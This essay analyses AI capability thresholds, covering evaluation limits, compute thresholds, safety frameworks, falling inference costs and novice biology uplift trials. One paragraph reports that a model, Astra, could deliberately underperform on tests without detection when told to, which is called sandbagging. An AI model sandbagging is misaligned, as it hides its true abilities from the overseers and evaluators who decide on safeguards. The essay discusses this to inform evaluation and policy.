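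Errors in the other direction may be more dangerous, because they make a model seem safer than it is. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but doubts that one of the automated tests showed the model's full ability. On an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic gave the model about $50 worth of computation. The people it was compared with had two to three hours each, at wages of perhaps $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The CB-2 judgment rested mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons.

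A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, Astra was able to do so. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be, although this result doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its real tests. OpenAI's framework calls for assuming a cautious upper limit on a model's ability if sandbagging becomes a problem.

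### Limits on computing power and machines

Lawmakers often want a stand-in for performance that doesn't rely on tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on tests.

A legal limit on training computation becomes less reliable as better methods reach the same capability with less training. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today and the amount needed halves every year, then in three years a model could have that ability with an eighth of the computation, well under the legal limit. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's rules,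 says that the company's own framework, a separate document, doesn't depend on legal limits on computation.

Lowering the limit on training computation each year would keep up with better methods, but as hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary developers will exceed any fixed limit and want it raised. The same limit can therefore miss dangerous models while catching harmless ones.

The United States had a similar experience with supercomputers. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, partly because the machines could help in designing nuclear weapons. It kept raising the speed above which a licence was required as ordinary computers caught up. For civilian buyers in those countries, the limit rose from 7,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002. But a weapons calculation that a 7,000-million machine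 could do in 1996 was no less dangerous six years later. The new limits reflected what the government could still hope to control, so the increases did not mean that the danger was receding.

Export limits on DNA synthesisers are better designed in one respect, because they include reliability. The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on goods that could help to make chemical or biological weapons, lists automated machines that can make continuous nucleic acids of more than 1,500 letters with error rates below 5 per cent in a single run. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5 per cent refers to letters or to whole pieces. If it refers to letters, a piece of 1,500 letters could contain up to 75 errors on average, whereas if it refers to whole pieces, at least 95 in 100 would have no errors. If ordinary laboratory equipment comes to meet the conditions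 for both length and accuracy, governments will face the same choice that they faced with supercomputers.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed a new stand-in, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds based partly on this measure, which it calls the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Unlike training computation, perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods. But it isn't tied to any particular harm or actor, so it could show that a model had become more capable but not which harms it had made possible.

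### Who decides?

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The pass marks are only indicative, and the group also uses "holistic judgment". Some judgment is clearly necessary, because under a fixed rule the group would have had to accept Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench at face value. But the people making these judgments work for a company that loses money when it delays a model.

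*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI scored 33. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study graded only what the companies had written down, so a company with good unpublished practices would score lower than it deserved. It also graded an older version of Anthropic's policy.

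Their clearest example of a company setting its own threshold is xAI. The draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had cyber capabilities above the draft's thresholds. xAI may have removed the thresholds for other reasons, but outsiders can't check.

California's SB-53 may encourage large developers to be vague. They have to publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Violations are easier to catch when a company has committed to a precise threshold than when it has promised to act "as appropriate".

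Competition is another pressure. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

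So far, though, OpenAI's best-known decisions have leaned towards caution. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. The company said it wanted to be open with the public and security experts about a possible shift. It had also committed to start on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, because they take time to build.

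The main reason to act on a mere possibility is that treating a dangerous model as harmless does more harm than treating a harmless one as dangerous. Suppose the first mistake does 19 units of harm and the second does 1, through delay and extra security. If p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, precaution is worthwhile when 19p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 5 per cent. A developer who waited for proof would act far too late. At such a low threshold, many precautionary designations should turn out to be wrong, and people may take them less seriously if nobody explains this beforehand.

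OpenAI's caution had limits. Its framework calls for the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls, while other work continued. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but two months later Help Net Security was still citing the version from April 2025. OpenAI may have done everything the framework requires, but it also decided what those requirements were.

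An outside check would help most when it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found it highly concerning that Anthropic had not asked any third party to examine its CB-2 finding, although it had shared a version of the model with outsiders for other risks. Until such checks are routine, the date of an official designation is best read as the date a company decided to act, because the model may have crossed the threshold earlier or not at all.

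## Tracking an affordability threshold

OpenAI's finding about Astra shows when a capability arrived, but not how many people can afford it. That number usually starts small and grows. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this growth with a simple model. They built the model for the cost of training AI, but much of the reasoning applies to other technologies.

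### Why the same result gets cheaper

Suppose an organisation spends i dollars on training a model. Its hardware turns the money into a number of arithmetic operations, b = f_h(i), and its algorithms turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of the hardware and f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Performance is a directly measurable quantity, such as the share of photographs a model labels correctly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, which are the practical problems a model can solve. Capabilities may appear abruptly even while performance rises smoothly.

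Both functions improve over time because engineers make chips that do more operations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. The same investment therefore buys more performance each year, which is the *performance effect*. As a result, the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, which is the *access effect*. If $1 million bought exactly the required performance last year, it buys more than that this year, so someone who wants only the required performance can spend less.

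The two kinds of improvement multiply. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every 24 months, and that better algorithms halved the operations needed for a fixed result in image classification every 9 months. If T is the number of months in which the cost of that result halves, then

1/T = 1/24 + 1/9

which makes T about 6.5 months.

The actual prices fit this well. Training a model to label 93 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or a halving about every 6.3 months. The match is partly luck, since the estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that better algorithms caused most of the fall. Cheaper chips alone would have brought $1,000 down to about $250, so tracking only hardware prices would have missed most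 of the change.

### Who gets there first

Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors who want "Capability X": a large developer that spends heavily to stay at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model that has it. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to first, then the company, and eventually the individual.

If the capability costs C when the first actor reaches it, and the cost halves every T months, an actor with a smaller budget B has to wait T·log₂(C/B) months. The table shows this wait for hypothetical budgets and an initial cost of $100 million.

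| Actor | Budget | Wait if the cost halves every 6.3 months | Wait if it halves every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $100 million | none | none |
| Company | $5 million | 2.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Individual | $10,000 | 7 years | 27 years |

The large developer also benefits from falling costs while the others wait. After seven years of the faster decline, its $100 million buys as much training as $1 trillion would have bought at the start. By then it will probably have discovered several further capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

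Large developers have also raised their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

This changes the first date but not the later ones. Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $1.6 billion to train today, and that cost falls by three quarters each year. A developer with a constant budget of $100 million can afford it in two years. If the developer also quadruples its budget every year, it can do so in one. The individual waits just as long either way, so the gap between the first dangerous model and the last widens only because the first arrives a year earlier.

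The biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, but not always. Smaller actors catch up where performance has a ceiling, as they did with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Some dangerous capabilities may also not need much computation. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the operations that training GPT-3 did. A fairly small laboratory could build a biological design tool of that kind, and a government that watched only the largest training runs might miss it.

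The first developer to reach a dangerous capability also may not notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available.

### What it costs to use a model

Most people who use AI never train a model. They pay a developer for access or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. For them, the affordability threshold is the price of using a model, and estimates of how fast that price falls differ enormously.

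In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, instead measured the cost of whole answers, including everything the model wrote on the way to them. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they identified the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They found that a fixed level of performance has become about 13 times cheaper every year since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

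Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the same report. OpenAI's o3 model reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. Few customers save that much, because few switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears. Developers may also have trained their models for these tests, which would make the price drop look steeper than it is for useful work.

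Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the price of running whole tests. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they found a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute roughly a threefold decline each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Competition can't lower prices indefinitely, because sellers can only cut their margins so far. The rate also varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, they had so few models that the data are compatible with no decline.

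They also found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two findings are compatible. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new best result costs ten times as much as the previous best.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline, using an index of 21,024 posted prices adjusted for each model's capability. The price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. An earlier version of the paper included a result on the price of a completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data were insufficient to tell whether the price had risen or fallen.

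The studies disagree partly because Zhu's index covers models of all qualities, whereas Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to get a given result. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, and those prices fell by only 37 and 57 per cent a year.

The rest may have to do with the number of tokens a model uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a case in which the price per token would have been badly misleading. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, so each token must have become nearly three times as expensive.

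Zhu's data are still useful for predicting when a price will cross a threshold, because they show that prices fall in steps. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, and in both months new models had just entered the market. The prices of models already on sale barely moved, with an index that followed each model's own price falling by just 7 per cent a year. Tracking when a capability becomes affordable therefore requires checking every new model, especially the small cheap ones, rather than waiting for the original's price to fall.

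The price should also account for reliability. If an attempt costs $100 and one in ten works, a success costs $1,000 on average, as long as the user can recognise it. If a better model works half the time at the same price per attempt, a success costs $200. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the cost per correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another.

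Even a single test can give quite different estimates of how fast costs fall. For one coding test, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* gives halving times of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.4 months, depending only on the method used to fit a line to the data. Over a year, the cost would fall about 30-fold at the slowest rate and about 4,000-fold at the fastest.

### Models that anyone can run

Even when a company's model is cheap, the company can refuse an attacker's requests and close their account. No company controls access to an open-weight model in this way. In the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the best-value models at low and middling prices were open-weight, while most of the top scores came from closed models.

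In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about a year. The lag may have shortened, but the estimates may not have used comparable methods.

Each of these series is the right one for a different purpose:

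| What someone wants to know | What to track | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who could train a model this good? | Training cost of a fixed result | Halved about every 6 months for image classification, 2017–2021 |
| Who could pay for a known capability? | Cheapest cost of a fixed result | 5 to 13 times cheaper a year |
| Who could pay for the newest capability? | Cost of running the best model | 3 to 18 times more expensive a year |
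| How are prices moving across the market? | Price per token, adjusted for quality | About 40 per cent cheaper a year |
| Who could avoid the developer's safeguards? | Lag of open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |

A malicious user who needs one specific capability is more like the bargain hunter in Epoch AI's report than the average customer. The figures to watch for misuse are therefore the lowest price of a fixed result and the open-weight lag. Someone relying on the market-wide index could think there are years to spare when there are only months.

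### Expensive to run at first

Until a few years ago, a developer paid a great deal to train a model and customers then paid very little to use it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this is changing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which he thinks helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but somebody has to pay for the longer reasoning every time a model does it.

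Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Running the model with a hundred times more computation raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because training raised the score about half as much, he estimates that matching the first gain would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times more training.

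If Ord is right, the first model with a dangerous capability may cost so much to run that few people can afford to use it for harm, even if anyone can open an account. There would then be a gap between the performance threshold and the affordability threshold, as there was for the drones.

Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts that the high costs will last. In its hypothetical example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord studied how the cost of METR's tasks changed as models improved, but included only models that were the best available at their release, so his data couldn't show old capabilities getting cheaper. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on too few data points, read from charts whose axes had no numbers, and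 that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since.

Redwood Research tested this more directly by estimating the longest task that AI could complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a human would cost. The fractions ranged from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Even under tight limits, that length doubled about every three months. So extra spending can't explain most of the recent progress, and any protection that high running costs provide is probably brief.

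Epoch AI gives reasons why the fall in prices might slow. A model below a certain size may be unable to do complicated work however well its developers train it. Many cheap models learn by imitating the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest. An attacker who needs many steps in a row to go right might therefore have to wait longer for an affordable model than the price data suggest.

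High running costs also help people who test models. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that models do better when people spend more on running them, and that the price of any given result soon drops. A tester with a small budget therefore sees only what is cheap today. But if costs fall tenfold a year, a tester who spends a hundred times an attacker's budget can see roughly what that attacker will be able to do in two years.

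### Cheap DNA is not a cheap weapon

People often cite the falling price of DNA as a reason to fear biological weapons. The cost of sequencing (reading) DNA fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, according to Pplware's account of a report by Epoch AI. AI's cost fell far faster, but the costs of the other technologies in the comparison fell more slowly. Computation became 1.51 times cheaper a year between 1940 and 2001, and lithium-ion batteries 1.16 times cheaper a year between 1991 and 2024.

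The cost of sequencing a human genome fell much faster than average between 2008 and 2012, then levelled off. The best-known record, kept by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, puts the cost at about $95 million in 2001. New kinds of machine then cut it from about $3 million at the start of 2008 to under $8,000 four years later. If that trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $20 by 2016, but it still cost around $1,000. In 2022 it cost about $500.

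The price of sequencing is the wrong one to track for weapons, because reading DNA helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Cheap sequencing makes it practical to look for new diseases in sewage, for example. The price of synthesis, or writing DNA, is a better measure. It fell from several dollars per letter around 2000 to roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, and has fallen more slowly since.

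But even synthesis is only one input. Suppose a hypothetical project to make a dangerous organism would cost $1 million, including $50,000 for DNA. If DNA became a hundred times cheaper, the project would still cost over $950,000. Nearly all of that would pay for staff, equipment, failed attempts and a means of delivery, and laboratory skill may be hard to buy at any price. The price of an American thermonuclear bomb was similarly misleading because it left out the cost of the industry that built it.

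A cheap input matters mainly to people who have everything else they need. To find the affordability threshold for a weapon, someone would have to add up what every step would cost a particular group and find which step that group can't pay for.

An input can also become more dangerous without becoming cheaper. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies, many of which check the customer's identity and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, warned in a 2023 report that these machines could allow people to avoid such checks, and recommended that manufacturers screen both buyers and sequences. Even if DNA from a benchtop machine cost more per letter than mail-order DNA, the machine could increase the risk by removing a point at which an order might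 be refused, and a price index would not show this increase.

Control over a service that users depend on can be quite effective even when it is easy to evade in principle. Sandberg gives the example of a 2006 US law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Determined gamblers found ways around it, but it kept a large American market from developing. Similar control over DNA orders would give some protection against casual misuse, but much less against a determined group that needs only one order to get through.

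### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

If a capability appears first in a few expensive systems and spreads later, there is time to prepare in between. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. She proposed the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), arguing that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is a poor long-term plan and that governments and companies should use the buffer to make society more resilient. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about what they call a critical period. They want large developers to share their findings with governments, because defence depends on how soon somebody learns of the danger.

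The length of the buffer depends on how far the price has to fall and how fast it does so. If a capability costs C at first, a dangerous group can pay B, and the price falls by a factor of k each year, the buffer is

ln(C/B) / ln(k)

years. The table starts from Epoch AI's hypothetical price of $50,000.

| How fast the price falls | Time until it costs $500 | Time until it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
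| 40 per cent a year, as in Zhu's index | 9 years | 13.5 years |
| 1.84 times a year, as for DNA sequencing | 7.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 5 times a year | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times a year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13 times a year | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

When prices fall slowly, the attackers' budget matters a great deal. At the rate for DNA sequencing, a group with a tenth of the money has to wait almost four years longer. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it waits less than 11 months longer, so misjudging the group's budget by a factor of ten shifts the estimated date by less than a year. The rate is harder to be sure of, which makes the date of the crossing uncertain too.

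The cost of a new capability may fall a hundredfold in less than 1.8 years. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Epoch AI's data, costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level, by 66 per cent a quarter, compared with 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One explanation is that the first developer to reach that level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If the quarterly rate slows steadily from 66 to 32 per cent over those two years, a hundredfold fall takes about 16 months, compared with nearly 22 at the average rate.

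Some defences take longer to put in place than a 16-month buffer. A hospital might need three years to replace vulnerable software, so it would have to start before the capability existed.

The main objection to relying on a buffer is that a developer can end it quickly by publishing a model's parameters. Others can then use the model without paying to train it, and Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer can't take the parameters back or add safeguards later. The American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s ran into the same problem. Sandberg attributes its failure largely to how easily people could move algorithms and code around, along with the growth of trade over the internet. Thieves could also end the buffer secretly by stealing a model's parameters.

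This objection seems right about training, but running a published model still takes computation. If each task takes $50,000 worth, most individuals can't afford to use the model even if they have its parameters. Ord's argument therefore gives some reason to think that a little of the buffer would remain after a release, but only until running costs fell, and it would offer no protection against a state or a rich criminal group. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance has tended to reach consumer hardware within a year.

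The buffer therefore lasts only as long as the quickest route to the capability takes. For cyberattacks in 2026, the quickest route for most people was probably an open-weight model, which suggests a buffer of four to seven months rather than the roughly two years that falling prices would give. Its length depends on what a few companies decide to publish. It could drop to zero with one release, or grow if the developers of the best open-weight models stopped releasing them, and nobody could have predicted either change from price trends.

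Defenders can use the time better in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a developer can use its new model to find and fix flaws before weaker models can be used to exploit them, so even four months may help a lot. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where a very capable model might not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model had helped design. In that field, the extra time is useful mostly for defenses that don't require the better model, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

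## Testing whether a crossed threshold matters in context

A capability can be cheap and well past its performance threshold on a test without changing what people manage to do. To check, researchers can give the tool to people like those who might cause the harm, give similar people everything except the tool, and compare how many in each group complete the real task or a safe substitute. The comparison measures *uplift*, which is how much a tool increases a person's chance of completing a task. AI help with biology is a good case to study because the models' test scores have turned out to be quite different from their usefulness in a laboratory.

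AI models have outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, but novices who took the test with AI help scored only 28 per cent.

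The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study of eight sets of problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

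### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

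Three of the tasks form a core series that stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial can't replicate by itself, so it was fairly safe to work with. The table combines the main result with the success rates for each task reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
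|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, the main outcome Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among those who attended nearly every session, people with AI did significantly better at keeping cells alive. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

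### What nine completions can rule out

The AI group's completion rate of 5.2 per cent was 0.79 times the internet group's 6.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or raising them to more than two and a half times what they were. At the upper limit, about 17 per cent of novices with AI would complete the sequence. So the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models let most novices complete the sequence in eight weeks, but it can't rule out an extra ten in every hundred. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

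Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

They later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to be the same as before.) The model puts the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

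The gain on a whole project can differ from the gain on each task. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be nearly 2.9 times as likely. But the tasks in the trial weren't independent. Only people who had kept their cells alive could try to produce the virus, and 12 per cent of the internet group produced it. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2 per cent of the group would have completed all three tasks, but 6.6 per cent did. The same few capable people seem to have succeeded at all three. The model's estimate for the core sequence is therefore lower than 2.9, at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

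An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the most able ones, who matter most for the risk. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others at keeping cells alive, and found no clear difference. They had too few successes at the harder tasks to run the same check.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home, whereas a determined group could spend years on the work.

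### Poor advice or unskilled hands

Better AI models could help novices a great deal if bad advice from the current models caused their failures, but might not help much if the novices lacked hands-on skill. At first, a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the problem in the trial. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch people work, as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

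In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. But many had asked for several sets, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of these succeeded.

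The success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The true figure could be lower, because those who chose wrongly might also have been worse in the laboratory. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If good advice had brought all of them to the hands-on stage and 41 per cent had succeeded there, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better.

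This makes the trial less reassuring about current models than its main result suggests. A repeat still might not find a large effect, because the AI group could fail at the later tasks, where the models' advice may not have been the problem.

### Waiting for a trial with newer models

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, tests whether AI agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is closer to real laboratory work than most written tests, but it measures the performance of the models, not of the people they might help.

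One of the trial's organisers explains in a post for METR (2026) why such trials are rare. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology test, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He suggests a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial finds a problem, the company can then strengthen the safeguards on models it has already released, though this doesn't work for open-weight models. He notes that similar studies of expert teams would be much harder to run, so the people most likely to succeed may be tested last.

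Forecasts are a poor substitute for a trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's result. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median, 40 per cent, was the least accurate of any group. After learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7 per cent to complete the sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026. They had not seen the later analysis of the models' mistakes, so this forecast may be too low.

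### From uplift to risk

Even an exact measurement of uplift wouldn't be enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on who would try to cause one and what would stop them. The best-known attempt to estimate that likelihood is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

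Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, the institute then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

The experts raised their estimates because they took the test score as a sign that AI could help people do dangerous work. But the novice trial, which included o3 among its models, found no significant help with the core sequence. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters about this result, the median estimate of a similar risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The experts' higher estimates therefore don't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5 per cent.

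All of these figures are judgements, and there is hardly any record of such epidemics to check them against. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The medians are also hard to reconcile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. That is lower than the estimate for a high score on a written test, even though such a score would be far less alarming. Small differences between such numbers probably mean very little.

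GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calculates how the risk would change if AI let an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

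The largest effect that the novice trial couldn't rule out was also roughly an extra ten in every hundred. Its tasks were simpler than making influenza, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the trial was too small to rule out a change that would matter a great deal on GovAI's assumptions. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 160 people per group, twice as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 17 per cent.

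### Obstacles that a better model leaves in place

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 National Academies report, gives a framework for assessing four factors separately: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the people involved need, and how far others could limit the harm. A model that gives better laboratory advice makes the technology more usable and may reduce what people need to know, but it doesn't necessarily make the result a better weapon.

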